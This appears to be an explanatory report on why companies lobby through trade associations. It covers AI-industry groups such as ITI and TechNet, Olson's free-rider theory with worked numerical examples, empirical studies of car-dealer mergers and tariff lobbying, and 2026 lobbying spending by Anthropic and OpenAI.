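# Why corporations route political positions through trade associations

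## What trade associations are and which ones speak for AI companies

A trade association is a membership organization that firms fund, usually through dues, to advance interests they share. Trade associations write to lawmakers, testify at hearings, set industry standards, run conferences and go to court. A large company commonly belongs to several. Companies also lobby directly, approaching officials in their own name through their staff or hired lobbyists. When an organization that a company funds or belongs to lobbies on its behalf, this is called indirect lobbying.

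Many companies advocate both directly and through trade associations. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, publishes a list of its association memberships and explains there that it uses its own policy team as well as these groups. Companies and associations can also back the same proposal. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* names 25 supporters of a plan by Senator Ted Cruz that includes the SANDBOX Act, a bill to let AI companies apply for relief from federal rules. The supporters include Meta and Microsoft, as well as the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), NetChoice, TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce, which technology companies pay to speak for them.

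Lobbying through trade associations has become contentious in AI policy. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, share associations with chipmakers, cloud providers and online retailers, and their positions sometimes differ from those of the associations. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, left ITI because it was lobbying against three bills that Anthropic supported.

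### Definition and legal form

*Why Trade Associations Matter* (Lawton, Rajwani and Minto, 2018) defines trade associations as formal organisations with multiple members that represent business interests in a specific context. That context can be narrow or broad. The Regional Airline Association covers one part of an industry, the National Association of Realtors covers a whole industry, and the US Chamber of Commerce accepts businesses of any size, region or sector. Membership is voluntary, so an association depends on its members for money. Recruiting more members brings in more dues but also more disagreement, and the paper cites research in which broad associations were replaced by narrower ones over time, or became narrower themselves.

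*Business Collective Action*, a review of management research by Buchanan, Christiansen and colleagues (2025), reserves the term "trade association" for bodies within one industry and calls multi-industry bodies, such as the US Chamber, "peak associations". It has a separate class for temporary organisations that businesses create and fund for a specific issue, including groups that pose as independent grassroots campaigns. Technology associations fit this scheme loosely because their members can be in different businesses. ITI has had Nvidia, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI as members at the same time, and a rule on chip exports affects a chip designer, a retailer with a cloud business, a phone maker and an AI laboratory differently.

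Most US trade associations are non-profits exempt from federal income tax under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. They may lobby far more freely than charities, provided they serve a common business interest and do not distribute their earnings to private individuals. Members pay dues, which often rise with company size. Executives from member companies typically sit on the board, while a president and paid staff do the daily work.

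An association that spends more than a small amount on lobbying federal officials must file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. It must report its lobbying spending, the issues and bills it worked on, and the houses of Congress and agencies it contacted. It does not have to disclose which member asked for a position or how the members divided over it.

### How a position takes shape

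No law prescribes how an association arrives at a policy position, and bylaws differ, but there is a usual process. A member raises an issue, or the association's staff notice it first. TechNet's *Benefits of Membership*, for example, promises members lobbying teams that track legislation and report on the status of bills and who is involved in them. The issue then goes to a policy committee made up largely of member companies' government-affairs staff. Association employees and committee members draft and edit the text together. The board approves positions that are new or contentious. On routine matters, or when a vote in Congress is days away, staff often act on their own authority within positions the board has already adopted.

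An association then states its position publicly in a letter, testimony or a court filing. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 produced two of the three. Anthropic had refused to lift its bans on using Claude for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance in the United States, and the Pentagon moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with every defence contractor. Reuters (2026) reported in *Big Tech Group Supports Anthropic in Pentagon Fight* that ITI sent a letter on March 4 expressing concern about the use of such a designation "in response to a procurement dispute". The letter did not name Anthropic, and its wording framed the dispute as a procurement issue that could matter to any member that sells to the government.

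ITI, TechNet, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Software & Information Industry Association later signed a joint amicus brief, a submission from an outside party with an interest in a case, in Anthropic's lawsuit before the federal appeals court in Washington. According to TechNet, the brief described the designation's effects on the wider technology sector and on the government's established contracting procedures. Lee (2026), in *Is it Easy or Tricky to Defend Big Tech*, reported that Microsoft also backed Anthropic in court, so direct advocacy again accompanied advocacy through associations. Lee also found that CCIA criticised the administration more sharply in its own statement than the groups did jointly, and that NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association made no statement. Associations with similar business models thus differed on whether to confront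 the White House.

Associations can also sue in their own right. CCIA runs a litigation centre that files amicus briefs and challenges laws in court, including in First Amendment cases that reached the US Supreme Court. It has also testified before the Senate in favour of limits on government surveillance.

The members were not so close together on ITI's next big letter. Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, reported that ITI wrote to the Senate and House Armed Services Committees at the start of September, asking them to strip three export-control bills from the annual defence policy bill:

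- The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress, and allow time for a review, before it approves licences to export sensitive chips to adversary countries.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their AI chips, as a measure against smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

ITI argued that the bills would hurt American dominance in world markets. Anthropic supported all three bills and ended its membership. An ITI spokesperson attributed the departure to "the broad consensus position of the ITI membership" against the bills. That consensus was not unanimous, since at least Anthropic disagreed. The spokesperson did not say how many members were on each side, or whether the position began with a vote, a committee, or a few companies that had the most at stake.

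### How many associations there are

The best recent count of national trade associations, an estimated 5,114, comes from *Do Trade Associations Matter to Corporate Strategies?* by two finance scholars, Hoberg and Neretina (2024). They started from a commercial directory of 36,164 national organisations of all kinds, kept the business associations, and removed chambers of commerce and groups concerned with non-business issues. The count therefore excludes the US Chamber of Commerce.

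Companies do not report their memberships to any central register, so Hoberg and Neretina inferred them from association websites. They searched archived yearly snapshots of the sites from 1999 to 2022 for the names of publicly listed companies and counted each company they found as a member. By this measure, 48.5% of listed companies belonged to at least one association in an average year. The average company belonged to 2.72, and one company belonged to 63.

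These figures are estimates with errors in both directions. Hoberg and Neretina warn that they may have undercounted because associations don't have to publish their member lists, although about 94% of the associations did so in at least some years. Their method could also overcount, because an association's website may mention a company only as a conference sponsor or in a news item. The sample covers only listed companies, so it excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private throughout the period.

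Most of these associations probably do little or no federal lobbying. Among those that reported a budget, the median was $1.1 million a year, which has to cover staff, an office and events as well as any lobbyists. The average was $4.3 million, raised by a few very large associations. These figures need some caution, because the directory lists the Vinegar Institute among the associations with more than $100 million a year, which looks like an error. Associations also develop standards, train people, advertise an industry's products and hold meetings, so much of their work is not political in the narrow sense. Nearly every association that answered the directory's question about meetings held at least one a year. Lawton and colleagues add that associations explain new regulations to their members and look after the industry's reputation, which all members share.

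### The associations active on AI

A small group of Washington trade associations does most of the associations' public work on AI, and they describe themselves in similar terms. *Information Technology Industry Council*, a profile on the website of NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, describes ITI as "the global voice of the tech sector". TechNet's *Our Story* calls the group "the Voice of American Innovation", and CCIA calls itself a unified voice for the digital sector. They have different strengths. ITI has a team devoted to government procurement, TechNet lobbies in all 50 states and has ten offices around the country, and CCIA has a litigation centre and an office in Brussels. BSA, also called The Software Alliance, lobbies governments worldwide for software companies, and announced in July 2024 that OpenAI had joined as a global member (BSA, 2024).

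Companies sometimes leave trade associations, as Anthropic left ITI, so an announcement that a company joined does not prove that it is still a member. The table therefore gives the date of the evidence for each entry.

| Association | What it is | Frontier developers on record | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) | Trade association for large technology companies | Google and OpenAI (Curi); Anthropic left | September 2026 |
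| TechNet | Network of technology chief executives and senior executives, with federal and state lobbying teams | Anthropic (TechNet) and OpenAI (TechNet) | Undated joining notices |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | International association of communications and technology firms, founded in 1972 | Google and Meta | 2024 |
| NetChoice | Association of online businesses that lobbies and brings lawsuits | Google and Meta | 2024 |
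| Chamber of Progress | Technology industry group that describes itself as centre-left | Google and Meta, as early backers | 2021 |
| BSA (The Software Alliance) | Association of business software companies | OpenAI (BSA) | July 2024 |
| Consumer Technology Association | Association of consumer electronics and technology firms; runs the CES trade show | Unconfirmed | – |
| US Chamber of Commerce | Peak association for business of all kinds | Publishes no full member list | – |
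| AI Alliance | Group of companies, universities and research bodies that promotes open AI development | Meta, as co-founder with IBM | December 2023 |

Several developers have joined more than one association. OpenAI joined TechNet and BSA and was an ITI member in 2026, so it belonged to three associations, each with a different set of members. Anthropic had also joined both TechNet and ITI.

The Frontier Model Forum is a different kind of body, although its members overlap with those in the table. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work on safety practice, including how to test models for dangerous capabilities and share what they learn about threats. In Buchanan and colleagues' terms, it is closer to a consortium, which a group of firms forms to meet a collective need, than to a trade association that lobbies on bills. Membership in the Forum is evidence that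 a developer cooperates on safety research, but readers can infer little from it about what the developer's trade associations are asking Congress to do.

### Why a large company would join

A small firm has an obvious reason to join an association, since it cannot afford a Washington office. The companies in the table can afford one, and they also act politically without associations. Meta and Microsoft put their own names to the Cruz plan, Microsoft went to court for Anthropic without going through an association, and OpenAI has its own national security policy staff, one of whom publicly argued against the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Such companies still join associations, and tend to do so as they grow. Axios (2024), in *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies*, reported that the AI developer Cohere and four other companies had joined TechNet, and explained that as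 companies get bigger and become involved in issues before Congress, they want groups like TechNet to support them and fight off bills they dislike.

Hoberg and Neretina found that among listed companies, association members tend to be larger and older, and that companies are most likely to join when their opportunities to innovate have declined. AI developers match this pattern reasonably well in size, but OpenAI and Anthropic are young companies whose opportunities to innovate have not declined. They are therefore unlikely to be joining for the reason a mature industry would, which is to protect what it already has.

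Dues are a small part of the puzzle of why a company with its own lobbyists stays in a trade association. Hoberg and Neretina put them at several thousand to several hundred thousand dollars a year, which they call modest for a listed company. The larger part is the loss of control. A company that lobbies directly decides what its lobbyists ask for, but in an association it shares that decision with competitors, suppliers and customers. Lawton and colleagues point to research in which the interests of an industry's largest firms drove most of what its associations did, and even a very large company may be overruled when others are larger or care more. Low dues can explain why a company would join without much thought, but not why it would keep paying an association that may argue against it in Congress, as ITI did with Anthropic.

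## Sharing the cost of lobbying and the problem of free riding

The usual explanation for lobbying through an association is that members split the cost. One campaign can serve a whole industry, so twenty firms that share a campaign each pay less than they would to run their own. But a firm can also benefit without paying, which economists call free riding. If a legislature repeals a rule that an industry dislikes, the repeal helps every firm in the industry, including those that never joined the association.

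The economist Mancur Olson (1965) built a general theory on this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Many political scientists had assumed that people with a shared interest would organise when something threatened it. Walker (1983) describes how Olson challenged that assumption, which was central to the work of David Truman, a leading theorist of interest groups. Olson concluded that a large group of self-interested members will usually fail to act, even if they all want the same thing and agree on how to get it.

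### Olson's argument

A favourable law is a collective good, meaning that once it exists, no firm in the industry can be excluded from its benefits. Olson (2008), in the economics dictionary entry *collective action*, gives the example of farmers who want a tariff on a crop they grow. The tariff raises the price for every grower, including those who paid no dues to the farm organisation that lobbied for it. One grower's dues are also very unlikely to decide whether the tariff passes. A grower who cares only about income therefore keeps the money and hopes that others will pay. If the others reason this way too, the organisation has no funds.

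A larger firm has more reason to pay for lobbying because it receives more of the benefit. Olson gave the example of property owners lobbying for a tax rebate, where the owner of vast estates saves much more than the owner of a cottage. In Olson's model, a firm acting alone spends money on lobbying only if its own benefit would exceed the total cost. It then keeps spending until its share of the industry's extra benefit equals the extra cost.

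### A worked example

Suppose that spending x million dollars on lobbying brings an industry a total benefit of 20√x million dollars. Each extra million therefore adds less benefit than the one before.

If the industry acted as a single firm, its net gain from spending x on lobbying would be 20√x − x. It should spend until one more dollar brings back exactly one dollar. An extra dollar brings back 10/√x, which equals 1 when x is 100. The industry then receives 200 and pays 100, for a net gain of 100.

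Now suppose that the firms act separately, and that one of them receives 40% of the benefit. This firm receives 8√x but pays the whole cost. An extra dollar of spending brings it 4/√x, which equals 1 when x is 16, so it spends 16. The industry receives 80, for a net gain of 64. The large firm receives 32 and keeps 16 after paying the cost. It easily meets Olson's second condition, since its 40% share is larger than 16/80, or 20%.

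A firm with 5% of the benefit receives √x when total lobbying spending is x. On its own, it would spend 0.25. But once the large firm has spent 16, another dollar of lobbying would bring the small firm only 12.5 cents, so it spends nothing and still gains 4, which is 5% of the total benefit of 80. The industry's net benefit is 36 below its maximum, even though each firm has made the best choice for itself.

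By the same algebra, any firm that acts alone and receives a share s of the benefit spends 100s², so spending falls quickly as the largest firm's share shrinks.

| Who decides how much to spend | Spending | Industry benefit | Industry net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm with 5% of the benefit | 0.25 | 10 | 9.75 |
| A firm with 40% | 16 | 80 | 64 |
| A firm with 60% | 36 | 120 | 84 |
| The whole industry | 100 | 200 | 100 |

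The firm with 40% of the benefit pays 100% of the cost, while its rivals together receive 48 without paying. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and added that he intended no moral judgement. Bargaining rarely helps the large firm much. It could threaten to spend less unless the small firms contribute, but for every dollar of benefit the industry lost, the large firm would lose 40 cents and a small firm only 5, so the small firms have little reason to believe the threat. However, the large firm may gain more control over what the association asks for, as members that pay most of the costs tend to do.

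The shortfall would disappear if each member paid the same share of the cost as it receives of the benefit. If the small firm paid 5% of the lobbying bill, its net gain would be √x − 0.05x, which is highest when x is 100. The large firm, paying 40%, would also want to spend 100. Tiered dues, which rise with a firm's size, roughly follow this arrangement, but they do not solve free riding because membership is voluntary. At a total of 100, the small firm pays 5 and receives 10, for a net gain of 5. If it quit and the others went on paying their 95, its net gain would be about 9.7.

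### Which groups act anyway

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough to pay for the collective good alone. The industry with the 40% firm is privileged. An industry made up of only 5% firms is also privileged if there are no start-up costs, since each firm would spend a little if nobody else did. In practice, a firm has to hire staff and learn how a legislature works before its lobbying has any effect. If that costs another 1 million, a firm acting alone needs more than 10% of the industry's benefit to gain more than it spends. Twenty firms with 5% each would then do no lobbying without an agreement to share the cost, even though the industry could gain 99 million.

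Twenty firms might well agree to share the cost of lobbying, because each can notice whether the others pay. Olson called such groups intermediate and thought that they might or might not organise. In a group of thousands, nobody notices one missing contribution. Olson called these groups latent and argued that they organise only if there is a selective incentive, which is a reward that goes only to members who pay or a penalty that falls only on those who don't.

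Olson's main example among the professions was the American Medical Association, which helped doctors defend themselves against malpractice suits, published medical journals and ran educational conventions. These services gave doctors good reason to join, and the association also used its size and income to lobby. Olson called its political power a by-product. He contrasted the association with the American Association of University Professors, which had much less political power. Professors got their journals and conferences from separate learned societies, so they didn't need to join the association that lobbied for them.

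Trade associations usually have fewer members than professional ones, and Olson thought this explained why there were so many. In one count he cited, 153 of the 421 associations in the metal products industry had fewer than 20 members. He also cited the political scientist V. O. Key, who found that in almost half of trade associations a handful of members paid nearly 50% of the cost. Business as a whole, by contrast, is a latent group. The National Association of Manufacturers had a few thousand members, but about 5% of them supplied about half the money, and the US Chamber of Commerce sold special memberships to very large companies. Olson argued this was why single industries often won tariffs and tax loopholes, while business as a whole failed to stop progressive taxation and the growth of social-welfare laws.

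Olson chose these mid-twentieth-century examples to illustrate his theory. They fit it, but they do not rule out other reasons small, concentrated industries might lobby well, such as having more money or simpler demands.

### What mergers did to car dealers' lobbying

If firms free ride, a merger should increase an industry's lobbying. The merged company receives benefits that previously went to separate companies, so it has reason to spend more. In the example, if the firm with 40% of the benefit bought rivals with another 20%, its spending would rise from 16 to 36.

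Moshary and Slattery (2024), in *Consolidation and Political Influence in the Auto Retail Industry*, tested this prediction on new car dealers. They collected records from the 27 US states that make lobbyists report their clients and pay. In each state, they identified the largest one-year increase in dealerships owned by a single company and compared lobbying in the four years before and after it. The sample contains 28 of these mergers, involving an average of 7.5 dealerships each.

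Car dealers suit the test because state legislatures decide most of the policies that matter to them, including the franchise laws that typically bar manufacturers from selling directly to consumers. Ownership is also so spread out that regulators have paid little attention to dealer mergers. Dealers therefore do not need to lobby for approval of a merger, which could otherwise explain an increase.

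Lobbying rose by 55–70% after a merger, or $135,000 to $175,000 a year in the average state, which is roughly the cost of one more lobbyist. The percentages are approximate because Moshary and Slattery read them directly from the coefficients of a logarithmic model. An exact conversion of their main estimate gives a rise of about 100%, but the margin of error runs from roughly 15% to 260%, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

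Another factor, such as the election of a more business-friendly legislature, could have encouraged both mergers and lobbying. To account for this, Moshary and Slattery used the fact that some metropolitan areas cross state lines. A company that buys dealerships in such an area gains less from lobbying one state, because many of its customers live in the other state and pay sales tax there. The merger should therefore reduce free riding less.

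The results fit this prediction, though not precisely. Lobbying rose most in states such as Texas, where car markets lie entirely within the state. In states where more of the market crosses a border, Moshary and Slattery found a statistically insignificant rise of 11% with one version of the model, and predicted a rise of 55% for New York with another. They also found no statistically significant change in lobbying in a state when the same companies made large purchases elsewhere, so a company's overall size does not seem to explain the result.

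Associations already did about 90% of the industry's lobbying before the mergers, and more than 80% of dealers belonged to their state association where Moshary and Slattery could check membership. The mergers therefore probably didn't work by bringing in new members. Instead, the associations' revenue rose by about $123,000 a year. Total revenue, which includes voluntary contributions to lobbying, rose immediately, while dues rose more slowly. Members could evidently still free ride by paying their modest dues and leaving the extra contributions to others.

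Moshary and Slattery also found free riding among rivals. They followed 36 dealers and regional associations that had no part in the mergers but had lobbied at some point. Where car markets lay within the state, these groups were 17 percentage points less likely to lobby after a merger. They accounted for less than 10% of the industry's lobbying, so total spending still rose.

The evidence on whether the extra money changed which bills became law is much weaker. Six states record which bills the dealers supported, and Moshary and Slattery estimate that a merger made such a bill 7.2 percentage points more likely to become law, compared with an overall pass rate of about 45%. They value this at $2.8 million for the dealers in the following year, or about $22 per car sold. But the 7.2 points are a prediction for a state with typical borders, and the average effect across the six states was close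 to zero. The same equation implies a fall of about 25 points in Massachusetts and a rise of about 52 points in Colorado, which is hard to believe. Six states are too few to establish how much consolidation changes the law.

Some support comes from outside the car trade. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) found large and lasting increases in lobbying by individual firms and trade associations after mergers. Mergers also affected whether companies set up their first in-house lobbying team, so consolidation can strengthen direct lobbying as well as associations.

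### Why associations with many small members exist

Car dealers are still mostly small businesses. Howe (2025) reported in *Dealer operators grow store counts as auto retail consolidation continues, NADA says* that 90.7% of US dealership operators owned between one and five stores in June 2025. Most of them pay for an association, although a simple reading of Olson suggests that few would.

Selective incentives explain much of this. State dealer associations offer guidance on regulations, training, conferences and help with employee insurance, all for low dues. Moshary and Slattery put the average at $915 a year for a dealership that sells 500 cars, or less than $2 per car. A small dealer that finds the services worth $915 has reason to join even if it doubts that its dues will change any law. In 2019 the average association in their data collected $490,000 of its $1.43 million in revenue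 from dues. The rest came from sources such as training programmes, car shows and contributions, so many associations have a considerable business apart from lobbying.

These services also make lobbying cheaper to start. Olson pointed out that a group organised for another purpose has already paid for its office, staff and mailing list, so it can add a lobbyist without first persuading thousands of firms to create an organisation. Large associations may also consist of many local groups whose members know each other, so someone who never contributes may lose standing. Olson counted this social pressure as a selective incentive too.

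### Criticisms of the theory

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1980 that Olson assumed members had too much information and too few motives. In Olson's account, a small member knows that its dues make almost no difference to the outcome. Moe replied that members have to guess how much influence they have, and that some overestimate it. A shop owner who believes an association needs every member may join for political reasons, even if its services are worth less than the dues. Moe also argued that people join because they agree with a group's aims or enjoy belonging to it.

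This applies to companies as well, since people decide which associations a company joins. An executive may value the status of a board seat or feel that a leading firm ought to support its industry. A company may also keep paying dues because it has always been a member and nobody has reviewed the decision.

Both points have reasonable replies. Large companies employ government-affairs staff whose job includes judging whether an association is useful, so they are less likely than a shop owner to misjudge their influence for years. Olson also limited his claims to organisations with an important economic purpose, and accepted that his theory was not very useful for religious or charitable groups. Most importantly, deciding to join is different from deciding to pay enough. Moe's argument can explain why a firm pays $915 in dues, but it is less able to explain why car dealers, most of whom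 were already members, spent more on lobbying after a merger.

A harder problem is that the theory can become impossible to disprove. If friendship, status and a sense of duty all count as selective incentives, Olson's followers can find one in any group that manages to organise. Olson saw a similar danger in defining small and large groups, and he refused to call a group small merely because it had succeeded in acting, since this would have made his claim true by definition. The theory is most useful when it predicts something that could prove false, such as a smaller effect from mergers near state borders.

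Earlier statistical studies of business lobbying had given Olson's theory surprisingly weak support. Drope and Hansen, in *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups*, noted that most research had examined the political activity of individual firms, and that little had examined how market structure affects collective action. The objection is fair, because a firm that does no lobbying of its own may be free riding or may be paying an association to lobby for it. But Bombardini and Trebbi, in their work on trade policy, found that firms in concentrated industries were more likely to lobby alone. Concentration may therefore raise total lobbying while reducing the association's share of it.

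### What the theory implies for AI developers

The argument about AI is an inference from the industry's structure. A rule that covers only the most capable general-purpose models, such as a requirement to test them before release, directly affects a few very large companies. Frontier developers are probably a privileged group on such rules, because any one of them might gain enough to justify paying for a lobbying campaign alone.

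Sharing the cost can still help explain why developers join associations, because each would otherwise spend too little. Suppose four developers each received 25% of the benefit in the worked example. One acting alone would spend only 6.25, and the other three would then add nothing, although the group would do best by spending 100 in total. With only four companies, each can see who is paying, and an association gives them a place to agree on a larger budget. Start-ups that build products on these companies' models could still benefit without contributing.

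The amicus brief that ITI and three other associations signed in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon was also a collective good. A ruling that limited the government's power to label a supplier a supply-chain risk would protect other contractors, including those that belong to none of the four associations.

Olson's theory assumes that members want the same result, but ITI's members disagreed about chip exports. By leaving, Anthropic could stop paying for the lobbying against the three bills, but if ITI succeeds and Congress drops them, the result will affect members and non-members alike.

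## When a firm lobbies alone, through an association or in a temporary coalition

Companies can share the cost of lobbying only if they would all benefit from the result. A government contract, a licence or a tariff on one product benefits a single company, which usually has to lobby for it alone, and its competitors may lobby against it. A sector-wide rule affects every company in the sector, which gives them a reason to lobby together. Companies can also form a temporary coalition with others that agree on one issue, regardless of which associations they belong to.

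Tariffs are useful for studying this choice because a tile maker, for example, can ask for a tariff on its own type of tile or join its competitors in asking for one on all tiles. *Competition and Political Organization* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2011) used trade policy to investigate why companies in some American industries lobby through an association while those in others lobby alone. It also cited survey evidence from the political scientist Kevin Hula that companies lobby jointly mostly for general laws.

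### How American industries lobby on trade

Bombardini and Trebbi used the reports that lobbyists file under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Each report names the client and the issues lobbied on, chosen from a list of 77 that includes international trade. The researchers matched 3,448 of the 3,466 companies and associations in their trade data to an industry by hand, using company websites and business directories. They then calculated the share of each industry's lobbying spending in 1999–2001 that came from individual firms. If firms spent $300,000 in their own names and their association spent $700,000, the firm share would be 0.3.

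On average, individual firms did 67% of an industry's lobbying, but few industries were close to that average. In 40–55% of industries, individual firms did more than 90% of the lobbying, and in another 15–20%, associations did more than 90%. In state capitals, associations did about 90% of car dealers' lobbying, which makes car dealers similar to the second group.

Bombardini and Trebbi tested whether two features of an industry could explain the difference. One was concentration, which they measured as the percentage of output that came from the four largest firms. The other was substitutability, or how readily buyers switch from one variety of a product to another when prices change. Buyers switch easily between brands of a standard chemical, for example, but less easily between products that differ in design or quality. The basic equation was:

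firm share = β₀ + β₁ × substitutability + β₂ × concentration + controls + error

The controls included capital per worker and average firm size. The table gives the main coefficients. The second column comes from separate regressions for substitutability and concentration, and the third from a regression that includes both. The last column adds further controls, such as total sales and the industry's geographic concentration.

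| Feature of the industry | Separately | Together | With further controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium substitutability, compared with low | −0.275 | −0.343 | −0.413 |
| High substitutability, compared with low | −0.182 | −0.245 | −0.328 |
| Concentration, per percentage point | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

Industries with more similar products and less concentration therefore did more of their lobbying through associations. The observed share of lobbying done by individual firms was an estimated 5.7 percentage points lower in industries with medium substitutability than in those with low substitutability. A ten-point rise in concentration goes with an estimated 1.4-point rise in that share. The first coefficient is larger, at 27.5 points, because it describes an underlying tendency that can go beyond 100%. Bombardini and Trebbi used a model that allows for this because individual firms did all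 the lobbying in 131 of the 324 industries in that regression.

The result for substitutability is the more robust of the two, because its coefficient grew with added controls. It does not fully fit the theory, which predicts a steady decline across the groups, because the middle group of industries differed more from the low group than the high group did. The coefficient for concentration fell by more than half and lost statistical significance when the regression included substitutability, then recovered somewhat with further controls. Both results are correlations across industries in one period, so some other difference between the industries could explain part of them.

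### Why competitive industries lobby together

These results are weaker evidence than they seem against Olson's free-rider argument, which implies that an industry of many small competitors will struggle to organise. The firm share measures how an industry divides its lobbying, not how much it does. If an industry's firms did no lobbying of their own and paid for one part-time lobbyist at their association, its firm share would be zero, and it would count as perfectly organised even if free riding had kept its budget tiny. The earlier version of *Competition and Political Organization* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2009) therefore goes too far when it calls the results surprisingly stark evidence against Olson's view.

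Bombardini and Trebbi's own model includes free riding and explains why firms might lobby together despite it. Two domestic firms make different varieties of a product, and each competes with a foreign firm that makes the same variety at the same cost. A tariff on the foreign variety lets the domestic firm raise its price by the amount of the tariff without losing customers to its foreign competitor. Tariffs reduce public welfare, which the government values, but it will grant one if the firms provide enough lobbying services, such as information and help drafting laws, to make up for the harm.

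A firm that lobbies alone gets a tariff on its own variety only. When it raises its price, some of its customers switch to the other domestic firm. The more similar the two varieties are, the more customers it loses and the less it gains from the tariff. An association instead asks for a single tariff on both varieties. The prices rise together, so neither firm loses customers to the other. But each firm considers only its own profit when it decides how much to contribute, so the association asks for a lower tariff than would be best for the two firms combined.

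To illustrate how the firms choose, suppose that the keenest buyer would pay $100 more than the product costs to make, and that the government values a dollar of lobbying services as much as a dollar of public welfare. Let s measure how substitutable the two varieties are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. When s is 0.5, a firm that raises its price by $1 loses as many sales as it would gain if the other firm raised its price by $2.

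With these numbers, the model gives a tariff of $25 if the firms lobby through the association, whatever the value of s. If they lobby alone, each gets a tariff of 100(1 − s)/(3 − 2s) dollars.

| Substitutability (s) | Tariff when each firm lobbies alone | Tariff through the association | What the firms choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $33.33 | $25 | Lobby alone |
| 0.2 | $30.77 | $25 | Lobby alone |
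| 0.5 | $25.00 | $25 | No difference |
| 0.8 | $14.29 | $25 | Lobby together |

A tariff of $33.33 would bring the two firms the most profit after lobbying expenses. Neither method produces a higher tariff than this, so the firms choose whichever gets them closer. Free riding lowers the association's tariff by $8.33 in every row. When the products are very different, this is a good reason to lobby alone. When they are similar, lobbying alone lowers the tariff even more, so the firms accept the free riding.

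The model's prediction about concentration is less clear because, in the version with many firms, two effects work in opposite directions. As the number of firms grows, buyers have more alternatives to any one product, so a tariff on that product alone is worth less. But free riding in the association also gets worse. Bombardini and Trebbi cite Paul Pecorino, who gave a different reason why less concentrated industries might cooperate. Firms that expect to deal with each other for years may keep paying for fear that cooperation would otherwise collapse. The collapse would be more damaging in an industry with many firms, since hardly any of them would lobby alone.

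How firms lobby may also affect what their industry gets. Bombardini and Trebbi found that industries that lobbied mainly through associations had higher tariffs and other trade barriers than those whose firms lobbied alone. They left open why. An association may be more persuasive, or an industry that already has strong political support may find it easier to unite.

### When firms in the same industry disagree

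In the tariff model, both firms benefit from the association's success, but this is often not true of real firms. Hanegraaff, Poletti and Aizenberg (2023) argue in *Economic globalization and the fracturing of business interest representation* that trade has split many European industries into a few large companies that gain from open markets and many smaller ones that lose sales to imports. An association that represents both groups has trouble agreeing on a trade position, and the large companies can afford to lobby without it.

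They tested this with almost 14,000 contacts between business lobbyists and senior staff of the European Commission, the EU's executive, from 2014 to 2019. For each industry, they calculated the share of firms that had branches or subsidiaries outside the EU. Their model predicted that individual firms would account for about 42% of the contacts in industries with few of these multinationals and about 65% in industries with the most, with associations accounting for the rest. Firms did most of the lobbying themselves in industries such as computer and electrical equipment, while associations did most of it in others, such as agriculture.

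The study also found more direct lobbying in concentrated industries, which supports Bombardini and Trebbi on that point. Its results fit a longer trend too. Hanegraaff and colleagues cite an estimate that individual firms' share of EU lobbying rose from 26% in 2008 to 41% in 2018, while business associations' share fell from 49% to 33%.

A simpler explanation is that multinationals are large and rich, so they can pay for their own lobbyists whether or not they disagree with anyone. Hanegraaff and colleagues had no data on individual firms' resources, and they inferred disagreement from an industry's structure rather than measuring it. But one of their checks supports their explanation. When they looked only at companies with operations in several EU countries, they found no significant effect on direct lobbying. These companies also tend to be large, but they work under mostly the same rules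 as domestic firms and so have less to disagree about.

### Why companies use more than one channel

Both studies measure how lobbying is divided between firms and associations, which can make the two channels look like rivals. If a company hires more lobbyists while its association does the same amount of work as before, the association's share falls. The published version of the tariff model also makes firms choose between lobbying alone and lobbying together, although real companies can do both and the largest ones usually do.

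A company may lobby both alone and through an association because a single bill often has a general part and a specific one. The association can argue that the bill would slow investment across the industry, while a member asks the same committee to change the one definition that affects its own product. The member benefits if either effort succeeds. An association also follows hundreds of bills, so it can alert a company to one that its own staff should work on. Once a company has paid for a Washington office, an extra meeting on an issue its association already covers costs very little.

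Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). It has also belonged to or backed several associations, so its large budget for direct lobbying has evidently not made them redundant.

Companies can share lobbyists without going through an association. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the first quarter. Thirty of them worked at private lobbying firms that represented at least two of the six companies. These clients share a lobbyist's contacts and knowledge of Congress, but each decides what to ask for.

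Companies in the same association may also lobby for similar things on their own. This would not prove that the association influenced them, because companies with similar interests tend to join the same associations.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend on their own lobbying

Anthropic and OpenAI both increased their direct lobbying in every quarter of 2026 for which figures are available. Fourth-quarter reports are due in January 2027.

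| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | $1.56 million | $1.02 million |
| April–June | $1.97 million | $1.20 million |
| July–September | $2.11 million | $1.53 million |
| Total | $5.64 million | $3.75 million |

Anthropic's first figure comes from its April report to Congress (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's comes from the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group critical of corporate influence, and agrees with the rounded $1 million in Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives the second-quarter amounts. These are consistent with the half-year totals of $3.53 million and $2.22 million in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting.

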